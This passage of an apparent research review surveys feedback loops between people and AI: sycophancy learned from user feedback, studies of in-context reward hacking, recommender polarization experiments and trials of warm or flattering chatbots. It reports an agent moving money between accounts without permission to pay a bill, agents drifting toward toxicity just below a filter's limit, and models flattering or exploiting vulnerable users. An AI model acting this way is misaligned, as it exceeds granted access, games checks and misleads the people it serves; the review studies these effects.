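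The same harms emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they were not limited to one small model. But the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what users rewarded, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority of users if those users reward harmful replies and are recognizable from what they write. The experiment did not measure how many real users do both. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten exchanges, training was unstable and harm did not clearly increase.

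### When the model cannot tell users apart

A later experiment found a different result when users did not state their wishes. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from zero to 50 per cent and kept the rest of the training the same.

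The model then responded to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in half of them. Before training, the model told 34 per cent of the posters whom readers had blamed that they were not in the wrong. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. Training without any such users left it almost unchanged.

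The model distinguished between posters who were and weren't at fault as well as before, but it became more likely to side with any poster. Explicitly asking for the truth made little difference. Among posters at fault, the endorsement rate rose by 11 points for those who asked to be told when they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no request.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model's behavior was closer to what Williams and colleagues had found. It endorsed nearly everyone who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore be more likely to single out vulnerable ones. One that knows nothing about its users may instead flatter everyone a little more, which spreads the harm to people who never wanted flattery.

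Comparing endorsement rates before and after training, separately for posters who were and weren't at fault, revealed this change. Reading replies one at a time would not reliably reveal it, because the original model also endorsed a third of the posters at fault. Standard benchmarks did not detect it either. Scores on a sycophancy benchmark stayed within about 4 points of the original for the Qwen models, and an empathy benchmark showed no pattern.

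Zhang and colleagues also checked publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. Compared with the models they were built from, five of the six usable ones more often endorsed posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. In one, Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30 to 64 per cent. These models also differed from their originals in other ways, so the user mix may not be the cause. The researchers had predicted an increase in advance for two of the models, and one of those did not clearly show it.

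Two people labelled 150 of the replies and largely agreed with the AI judges, so the result is unlikely to come from the judges' biases. But the users who supplied the reactions were simulated, and the training conversations were in Chinese while the test posts were in English. OpenAI's experience with a GPT-4o update in April 2025 suggests that real users' feedback can also make a model more sycophantic.

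### Loops while a model is running

A feedback loop can also form without any retraining, if a model reads the results of its earlier outputs before producing the next one. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI agent that tries to increase engagement with its social media posts. The agent looks at its previous posts and how they did, then writes new versions. The more rounds it ran, the more engaging and toxic the posts became.

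Pan and colleagues use the term "in-context reward hacking" for cases where a running model pursues a goal in a way that causes harmful side effects. "In-context" means the state is in the text the model reads, while its parameters stay the same. A developer who tested the model on a fixed set of requests would see only its first drafts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform blocks any post with a toxicity score above 0.5. The first draft scores 0.10, and each rewrite raises the score by 20%. The eighth rewrite still passes at 0.43, more than four times the first draft's score. The ninth scores 0.52, and the platform blocks it. The filter therefore limits the toxicity of each post, but it doesn't stop the agent from settling just below the limit. A rule that compared each rewrite with the first draft would catch the drift earlier.

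The agent can also refine its policy, or how it goes about a task. If it is supposed to pay a bill from an account with too little money, it may respond to the error message by moving money from another account without permission. A filter that checked only whether the payment was correct would miss this, but checking whether each transfer was authorised would catch it. As with the booking chatbot, the harmful step appears only after something goes wrong, so a test in which every tool works would not reveal it.

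The social media experiment had no human readers, so it shows how the agent responds to a simulated audience. Real followers might tire of the hostility or leave, which would weaken the loop, or they might post hostile replies and strengthen it.

Search can create a similar loop when an assistant looks up documents before answering and finds pages it wrote itself. *RAG Collapse* reports that responses collapse when the model wrote the retrieved documents. Checking that each answer matches its sources would not detect this, because the same model wrote both. To detect it, the developer would have to record where each document came from. Excluding the assistant's own pages would break the loop unless other sites had already copied them.

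## Field experiments on social media and video recommendation

Researchers have run experiments on social media and video sites to test whether recommender loops are as strong among real people as in simulations. Critics of these sites fear a loop in which people engage with political posts they agree with, the recommender shows them more of the same, their views harden, and they then engage with more extreme posts.

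### How researchers break into the loop

In the simplest design, researchers turn off the recommender for a random group of users, who instead get a chronological feed with the newest posts from accounts they follow at the top. To do this, researchers need either the company's help or a setting that users can change themselves. A browser extension that reorders posts, like the one that rearranged Google's search results, requires neither, but it works only on computers, and most people read social media on their phones.

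Researchers can use bots to test a recommender without human users. They give several bot accounts the same viewing history, then let some of them follow the recommendations to see where they lead. Bots have no beliefs to change, so to measure beliefs, some researchers build their own video sites, where they can manipulate the recommendations and survey human viewers, usually in a single session.

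### Whether recommendations lead to more extreme videos

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, picked 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Most of these histories came from people who watched far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar and one took a random video from the homepage.

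The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. On a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, the estimated gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos. The gap was small for people with centrist tastes and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A bot that always takes the top recommendation feeds each choice back to the recommender. If this loop amplified partisanship, the bot should have ended up watching more partisan videos than the person, but it watched less partisan ones.

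In a second test, bots with far-right histories switched to watching a centrist person's videos. After 30 to 40 of these, the sidebar showed almost no far-right videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few after 90.

YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce harmful content, so an experiment from 2023 cannot show whether earlier complaints were justified. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. More seriously, the comparison treats everything the real person watched as that person's own preference, even if years of recommendations had given them a taste for far-right videos.

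### Whether viewing changes attitudes

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a real YouTube video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that did not. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

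The slanted recommender raised the share of watched videos that came from the viewer's own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Choosing at random would have raised it by about 12 points. Attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the three experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, but only one found any, a shift of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and the escalation had no detectable effect on their views.

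A shift of 0.01 would have been too small for these experiments to detect. If a shift of that size happened every day and none of it faded, a viewer would move by 0.30 in a month, nearly a third of the scale. With the same daily shift, if nine tenths of the accumulated total faded before the next session, the total would never exceed about 0.011. Liu and colleagues surveyed people right after they had watched, so their data cannot distinguish between these two cases.

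Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for a week during the 2024 US election campaign. Their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later appeared in *Science*. After three days with ordinary feeds, a browser extension scored the political posts in each participant's feed for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for a random half of the participants. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts that suited the reader's politics.

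The main outcome was affective polarization, or dislike of people who support the other party. Participants rated their feelings towards those people from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-run trend in American affective polarization. The margins of error range from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. Anger and sadness during browsing also rose and fell with the number of hostile posts, but surveys the day after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. Piccardi and colleagues did not survey participants later to see whether the change in warmth lasted.

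The extension moved hostile posts lower in the feed, where people could still reach them by scrolling. Only the order of posts differed between the two feeds, so a moderator judging posts one at a time would have given both the same verdict. But the new order changed how people felt about their opponents.

In a larger and much longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some of the alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random user with an altered feed would be less polarized than a random user with an ordinary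 feed 50.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

Adding news had the largest effect, at 0.044 standard deviations, followed by promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones, at 0.042. The altered feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, and they rated their experience on the sites slightly lower.

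These results show no sign that reranking a feed for months does more than reranking it for a week. It should do more if small changes in the feed set off an amplifying loop. In the six-month experiment, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. In the one-week experiment, feelings towards the other party alone warmed by 2.11 degrees. But the comparison is loose, because the two experiments promoted and demoted different things. The longer one also didn't rerank feeds on participants' phones, and only 3,739 people answered its last survey.

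### Switching the algorithm on and off

The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with the cooperation of their owner, Meta. In papers published in 2023, Guess, Nyhan and their colleagues reported the effects of showing people fewer reshared posts, less content from like-minded sources, or a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes, even though the chronological feed substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the sites.

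Turning off a feed algorithm after years of use may not undo its effects, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Many readers had taken the earlier results as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the study's 4,965 participants had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

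| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who moved to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. People who left the algorithm did not become less conservative by the roughly 0.12 standard deviations expected if its influence simply reversed when it was gone.

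Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the result. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists and conservatives and fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and people who left it kept the accounts they already followed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. The list of followed accounts is part of the state, so the algorithm can still affect what people see in a chronological feed.

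This could also explain the results from Facebook and Instagram, but the evidence is indirect because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be easier to influence than those who had not. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

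### When the recommender learns from the experiment

A recommender may also change in response to an experiment. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found this on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For a week in 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which celebrities kindly told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. A reviewer would have approved every video. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave these videos a higher score in the feeds of a random tenth of its users, and it stopped promoting them to a user who had received one.

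Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the targeted group, although only 18 per cent of that group received a reminder. Total use rose by 2.18 per cent. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

Their explanation is that the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities. Because it rarely showed these users celebrity videos, it had little data to correct the mistake. The reminders supplied that data, and the recommender then adjusted to what these users enjoyed. In the weeks after the campaign, their feeds contained a larger share of videos about games, anime and sport, and the share grew most in categories that celebrity fans already tended to see. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change.

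The rise in use is well established because the platform assigned users at random, but the explanation is less certain. The share of celebrity videos grew by only 0.6 per cent of its earlier level after the campaign, while the share of gaming videos grew by 3.9 per cent. People who stayed up later might see more gaming videos because late-night feeds contain more of them. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

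### When the effect is collective

The experiments described so far compare individuals, but *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) examines a feedback loop that runs through a whole audience. Hundreds of people took turns using a news page whose ranking depended on what earlier readers had done. Each person clicked on an article and could then highlight it, which resembles liking a post. One version of the page showed everyone the same ranking and counted only clicks. The other gave left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers separate rankings and strongly rewarded highlights. People using the second version chose more extreme articles, and the choices of left-wing and right-wing readers were further apart.

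This happens because people with extreme views highlight more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 moderate and 20 extreme readers on the same side each click on an article that matches their views. Two per cent of the moderates and 15 per cent of the extreme readers also highlight it. If only clicks count, moderate articles lead 80 points to 20. If each highlight adds 100 points, as in the strongest setting the researchers simulated, extreme articles lead 320 to 240. They then move to the top of the page, where moderates click on them more often too.

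This loop works through the shared ranking, so nobody's tastes have to change. If a researcher gave extra weight to the highlights of a random half of these readers, comparing what the two halves read would show no difference, because both see the same list. D'Ignazi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole rankings. However, their experiment with people tested the two changes only in combination, and it measured what people read but not what they came to believe.

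The same difficulty affects every experiment that changes some people's feeds and leaves the rest alone. Write a for the effect on a person of changing their own feed, and b for the further effect on them of changing everybody else's. If a share p of users gets the new feed, then in the simplest case

change in treated users = a + pb

change in untreated users = pb

The difference is a, whatever the size of b. Changing the feed for everyone would have an effect of a + b.

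The 0.027 that Stray and colleagues measured is an estimate of *a*. If a platform reranked everyone's feed, people's friends would share different things, and politicians and journalists might write differently to get attention. Stray and colleagues expect these changes to strengthen the effect, partly because less polarized users share less polarizing posts. The changes could also weaken the effect if writers learned to disguise hostile posts as constructive ones, and the experiment cannot show which would happen.

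On the Chinese platform, b includes whatever the recommender learned from users who received the campaign and then applied to everyone else. Luo and colleagues think this spillover was small, because the campaign covered only a tenth of users and changed about one in 400 of the videos those users were shown each day. If the spillover pushed other users in the same direction as the campaign, the campaign's total effect was larger than their estimate.

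### Why simulations and field experiments disagree

Simulations and field experiments disagree partly because simulations of recommenders mostly track what people watch or buy, while the null results in the field mostly concern what people believe. In several of these experiments, recommenders clearly changed behaviour, including which videos people chose, whom they followed and how late they stayed up. The experiments have not shown that seeing different posts and videos quickly makes people's attitudes more extreme.

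There is a good case that this step is weak. YouTube's recommendations led bots towards milder videos, and a deliberately escalating series of videos did not affect viewers more than a constant one. Six months of altered feeds on three platforms changed polarization by a few hundredths of a standard deviation, and X's own algorithm did not detectably change it in either direction. Simulated users often get films or news only from the recommender, while real people also have friends, other websites and settled loyalties. Earlier research that Liu and colleagues review found that many viewers reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than recommendations.

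The argument that the experiments miss a stronger loop rests mainly on the results from X. A team that only switched the algorithm off would have found no political effect and might have concluded that the algorithm had none. Experiments on individuals also miss any effect that spreads through friends, writers or a shared ranking. Liu and colleagues add that their design, like nearly all research on YouTube, keeps the supply of videos fixed, although creators respond to what the recommender rewards.

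Short exposure is a convincing explanation for the null results from 23-minute sessions, but a less convincing one for the small effects after six months. Six months of data from adults is still weak evidence about a decade of use, or about teenagers. Data from X provide some direct evidence that effects persist after the algorithm is gone. It is harder to assess whether stable tastes explain the small effects. Seven weeks of X's algorithm changed opinions about current events but not party loyalty, so some attitudes are clearly more stable than others. But none of these experiments can distinguish tastes that people brought to a platform from tastes that the platform created years ago. Only a comparison between whole audiences can measure the collective effect, and so far such comparisons exist for reading choices on an experimental news page but not for attitudes.

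On balance, the evidence suggests that recommenders are unlikely to rapidly radicalise the average adult user. It is much less informative about slow or collective change, or about a small group of susceptible people. A loop that made one user in a hundred more hostile by one standard deviation would raise average hostility by only 0.01 standard deviations, well below 0.027, the smallest effect Stray and colleagues could detect with more than 9,000 participants.

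## Randomised trials of people who use an assistant for weeks

To measure a chatbot's effects, researchers randomly assign people to use different versions of it or to go without it, then survey them over several weeks. These trials have found small changes in what people want from AI and how they feel about other people, but hardly any change in general well-being.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting also diverge when people use chatbots that act like friends.

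The researchers asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. All the chatbots ran on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, but they differed in how strongly they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user. The researchers controlled this by adding or subtracting a fixed amount of a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to such behaviour. This gave five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (full of jokes, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience). The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or government policy.

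Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first conversation, the relationship-seeking versions (+0.5 and +1) scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings had fallen by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and risen by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

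Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. They also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones, even as participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

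Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the end of a month-long routine as much as steadily growing attachment. The same doubt applies to the finding that 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more developed this pattern.

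After four weeks, well-being did not differ measurably between people who used the relationship-seeking version of the assistant and those who used the relationship-avoiding version. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. For social health, which covered loneliness and contact with friends and family, the difference was 0.04, and the margin of error included zero. These margins are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects in either direction.

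People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to a chatbot only once. The policy group had better emotional health than these people, and the personal group had about the same. This suggests that personal conversations lacked a benefit that policy conversations had, rather than directly causing harm. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to have one conversation or four weeks of conversations.

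Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such short-term ratings overstate long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. Their results support a modest version of this claim. In the twentieth conversation, participants still found the warm versions more engaging, but by a much smaller margin. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have vanished after about 11 more conversations, but the trial ended before then. The overstatement matters most when warmth also causes harms, because developers then weigh those harms against an inflated benefit.

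Attachment, the likely harm here, peaked at the same strength as engagement, +0.5. At +1, people found the chatbot less appealing and became less attached to it. A developer who adjusted warmth to get the best ratings would therefore end up near the setting that makes people most attached. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already at about +0.28.

### Three weeks of flattery

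The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so this trial cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that varied flattery directly. It randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A second pass of the model removed any affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

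People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. They still preferred friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19).

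Users of the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real-world social contact, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version (d = 0.20). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random user of the sycophantic version would be less satisfied than a random user of the neutral one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

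The effect of flattery on where people sought advice also did not clearly grow. The difference appeared early and persisted, whereas an amplifying loop should have widened it. The sycophantic and neutral versions did not differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes: how well people felt understood by others, their intellectual humility and their tendency to rate themselves above average. Satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure. Like Wang's experiment on reassurance, the results for advice and satisfaction compare two chatbots, rather than comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't.

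In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with all three versions, without labels, and asked which they would most want to continue. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to cite the usefulness of its advice.

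Three exchanges with each version can only show a short-term preference, and that kind of preference weakened in the trial of warm chatbots. The appeal of flattery seems to have lasted better. Over the 12 conversations, users of the sycophantic version consistently found their assistant more helpful than users of the neutral version found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it. A developer who waited three weeks before asking for users' opinions would probably have kept the sycophantic version too.

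Results differ on whether the sense of connection grows. It declined over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues but rose slightly over three weeks with the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. It also rose in a five-day Google DeepMind trial (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*), in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. They felt closer to it each day and disclosed more, whether or not it had personal information about them.

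Differences in models, questions and timing may explain some of this. Kirk and colleagues first measured connection after a full week, by which time an early rise could already have ended. Someone with only the five-day results might mistake such a rise for the start of a long-term increase.

After the five days, users of two of the three versions were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, which fits the result on flattery. But every participant used a chatbot, so Akbulut and colleagues cannot tell whether the chatbots caused the drop or a week of dwelling on relationship problems would have done the same. Users of the third version, which drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts.

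### With and without a chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Replika users felt more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

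Only 155 people completed the trial. A two-group comparison of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but would usually miss effects as small as those of flattery. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large harm but provides little evidence about a small one.

It also includes a rare test of whether people come back when nobody pays them to. Participants talked to Replika or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, 22 per cent of the Replika users who answered a survey had carried on with it, compared with 62 per cent of the word-game players. A high rate would be expected for word games because many people already play Wordle out of habit, but most of the Replika users surveyed had not formed a lasting habit.

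In a five-week experiment that Guingrich and Graziano summarise, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues encouraged 89 people to talk to chatbots about their feelings and lives, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group grew more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them. They also came to enjoy other people's company more over the five weeks.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial without a comparison group of this kind. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning each to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In the updated report, they found no significant effect of any of these assignments on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic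 use.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever version they had. An amplifying loop, in which use causes loneliness and loneliness causes use, would produce this pattern. So would lonelier people talking to chatbots more, even if the chatbots had no effect on them. The researchers randomised the version but not the amount of use, so they cannot use their data to tell these explanations apart.

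The clearest evidence that ordinary use affects people's social lives comes from a trial in which people stopped using AI. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A random half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices.

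Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who went without AI for two weeks than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw others in person more often, but their mood, general well-being and working hours did not differ significantly from those of the one-day group. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for recipes and ideas that they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. No reviewer would object to a chatbot giving someone a good recipe, but the answer may remove a reason to contact a relative.

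However, only 7.7 per cent of the written responses described turning to people in this way. Participants also knew they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group a one-day break instead of none partly to reduce this problem, but a one-day break takes much less effort than a two-week one.

The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not depend on how much time they spent using ChatGPT each day. This would fit a habit that slowly displaces time with other people, but early adopters may also differ in other ways. Two weeks after the break, the group that had gone without AI for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. A brief interruption may therefore have lasting benefits, whereas the political effects of X's feed algorithm did not reverse when researchers switched it off.

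These results are compatible with the finding that warm chatbots had no effect on social health. That trial compared chatbots with one another, so it could not show whether all of them displaced some human contact.

### What one conversation can reveal

Some effects appear after a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then imagine raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26). These effects are about as large as those in the three-week trial.

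Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict or to repair it. But when Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 people after one conversation about a conflict, a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral chatbot did. If an effect appears only in comparison with a chatbot that challenges users, it may come from the lack of challenge rather than from flattery. The two teams also asked different questions.

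Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people how sure they were of various claims before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses changed how sure people were but reversed fewer opinions. Two answers can therefore make the same true claim but affect readers' beliefs by different amounts, and checking only whether the claim is true would not reveal this. The experiment measured beliefs right after people read the response, so it does not show how long the changes last.

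Other effects seem to require repeated use. The table compares the effects of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots in the two trials by Kirk and colleagues.

| Outcome | One conversation, surveyed about a month later | Four weeks of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +1.3, not significant | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious (0–100) | +0.9, not significant | +4.9 |
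| Emotional and social health | No significant effect | No significant effect |

A developer who tested one conversation and checked on users a month later would have found no effect. The first column does not rule out an effect that appeared on the day of the conversation and faded before the survey. The researchers did not measure these outcomes during the month, so the second column does not show whether changes accumulated or partly faded between sessions.

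### Errors that pass between people and AI

People's mistakes can influence an assistant's advice, which then influences their decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by importance for survival in an emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then revised it. People with worse initial rankings got worse advice. The more of a person's mistakes the assistant repeated, the less accurate the final ranking was.

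This is a small feedback loop within one conversation. It could widen the gap between people who know a subject and people who don't, because the people who most need correction get the least. But the researchers did not assign the mistakes at random, so some scenarios may have been harder for both people and AI. The researchers tried to adjust for this when they compared final rankings.

All the participants watched a video that warned them about sycophancy. Some also learned specific techniques, such as leaving their own assumptions out of their questions. This extra training made the assistant less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same place as the user had, but the assistant still repeated about as many of the user's errors.

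In an earlier study, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed that a bias can grow as it passes from people to an algorithm and then to other people. The first group judged whether sets of faces looked mostly happy or mostly sad, and they leaned slightly towards sad. An algorithm trained on their answers leaned further, and a second group who then worked with it became more biased. The task was deliberately ambiguous, so the second group had little besides the algorithm's answers to rely on.

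Neither experiment tests whether people lose skills over months of use, and the longer trials mostly measured feelings and relationships. There are two indirect signs of skill loss. People who gave up AI for two weeks felt more competent than the comparison group two weeks after the break ended, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not when it ended. They may not actually have been more competent. In Wang's single-session experiment, people whom a chatbot had only reassured recovered less well in a later task without it. A direct test would have people write, calculate or solve problems without help before and after months of assigned use.

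### What the trials miss

Most of these trials fixed the number of conversations. Someone who wanted to talk to the trial's chatbot again on Tuesday evening had to wait until Wednesday's session. A fixed schedule lets researchers measure how a given amount of use affects a person, but it interrupts any feedback loop by preventing a stronger urge from leading to more use. In the worked example of daily use, such a trial could not estimate g, the rate at which existing use leads to further use, because the schedule determines how much people use the chatbot.

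Fang and colleagues let people use the chatbot more than the required minimum, which preserved the feedback loop but made heavy use hard to interpret. A better design would randomly assign the version of the chatbot, let people use it as much as they like and record how their use changes over several months. If warmth or flattery sets off a loop, the gap in use between the versions should keep widening.

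Paying participants makes it harder to tell whether they would have used the chatbots otherwise. Guingrich and Graziano paid $110 for completing the trial, plus weekly bonuses, and warned participants that they might have to leave if they took part on fewer than four days a week. Participants averaged 6.6 days a week. Most of the Replika users stopped after the trial, so their frequent use during it was little evidence of how much they wanted to chat.

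Payment also affects who stays. Zhao and colleagues offered an $80 bonus for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day. Eighty-six per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. If the loneliest people in the one-day group were the most likely to leave, that group would look less lonely than it was and the trial would understate the benefit of giving up AI, whereas losing the most sociable people would overstate it. The researchers adjusted for measured differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for unrecorded reasons for leaving.

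The trial also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who felt they could not manage without it might have been affected most, but they would have been the least likely to volunteer. Other trials lost fewer people. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, 91 per cent of those who began the conversations reached the last session, and dropout did not differ between the versions.

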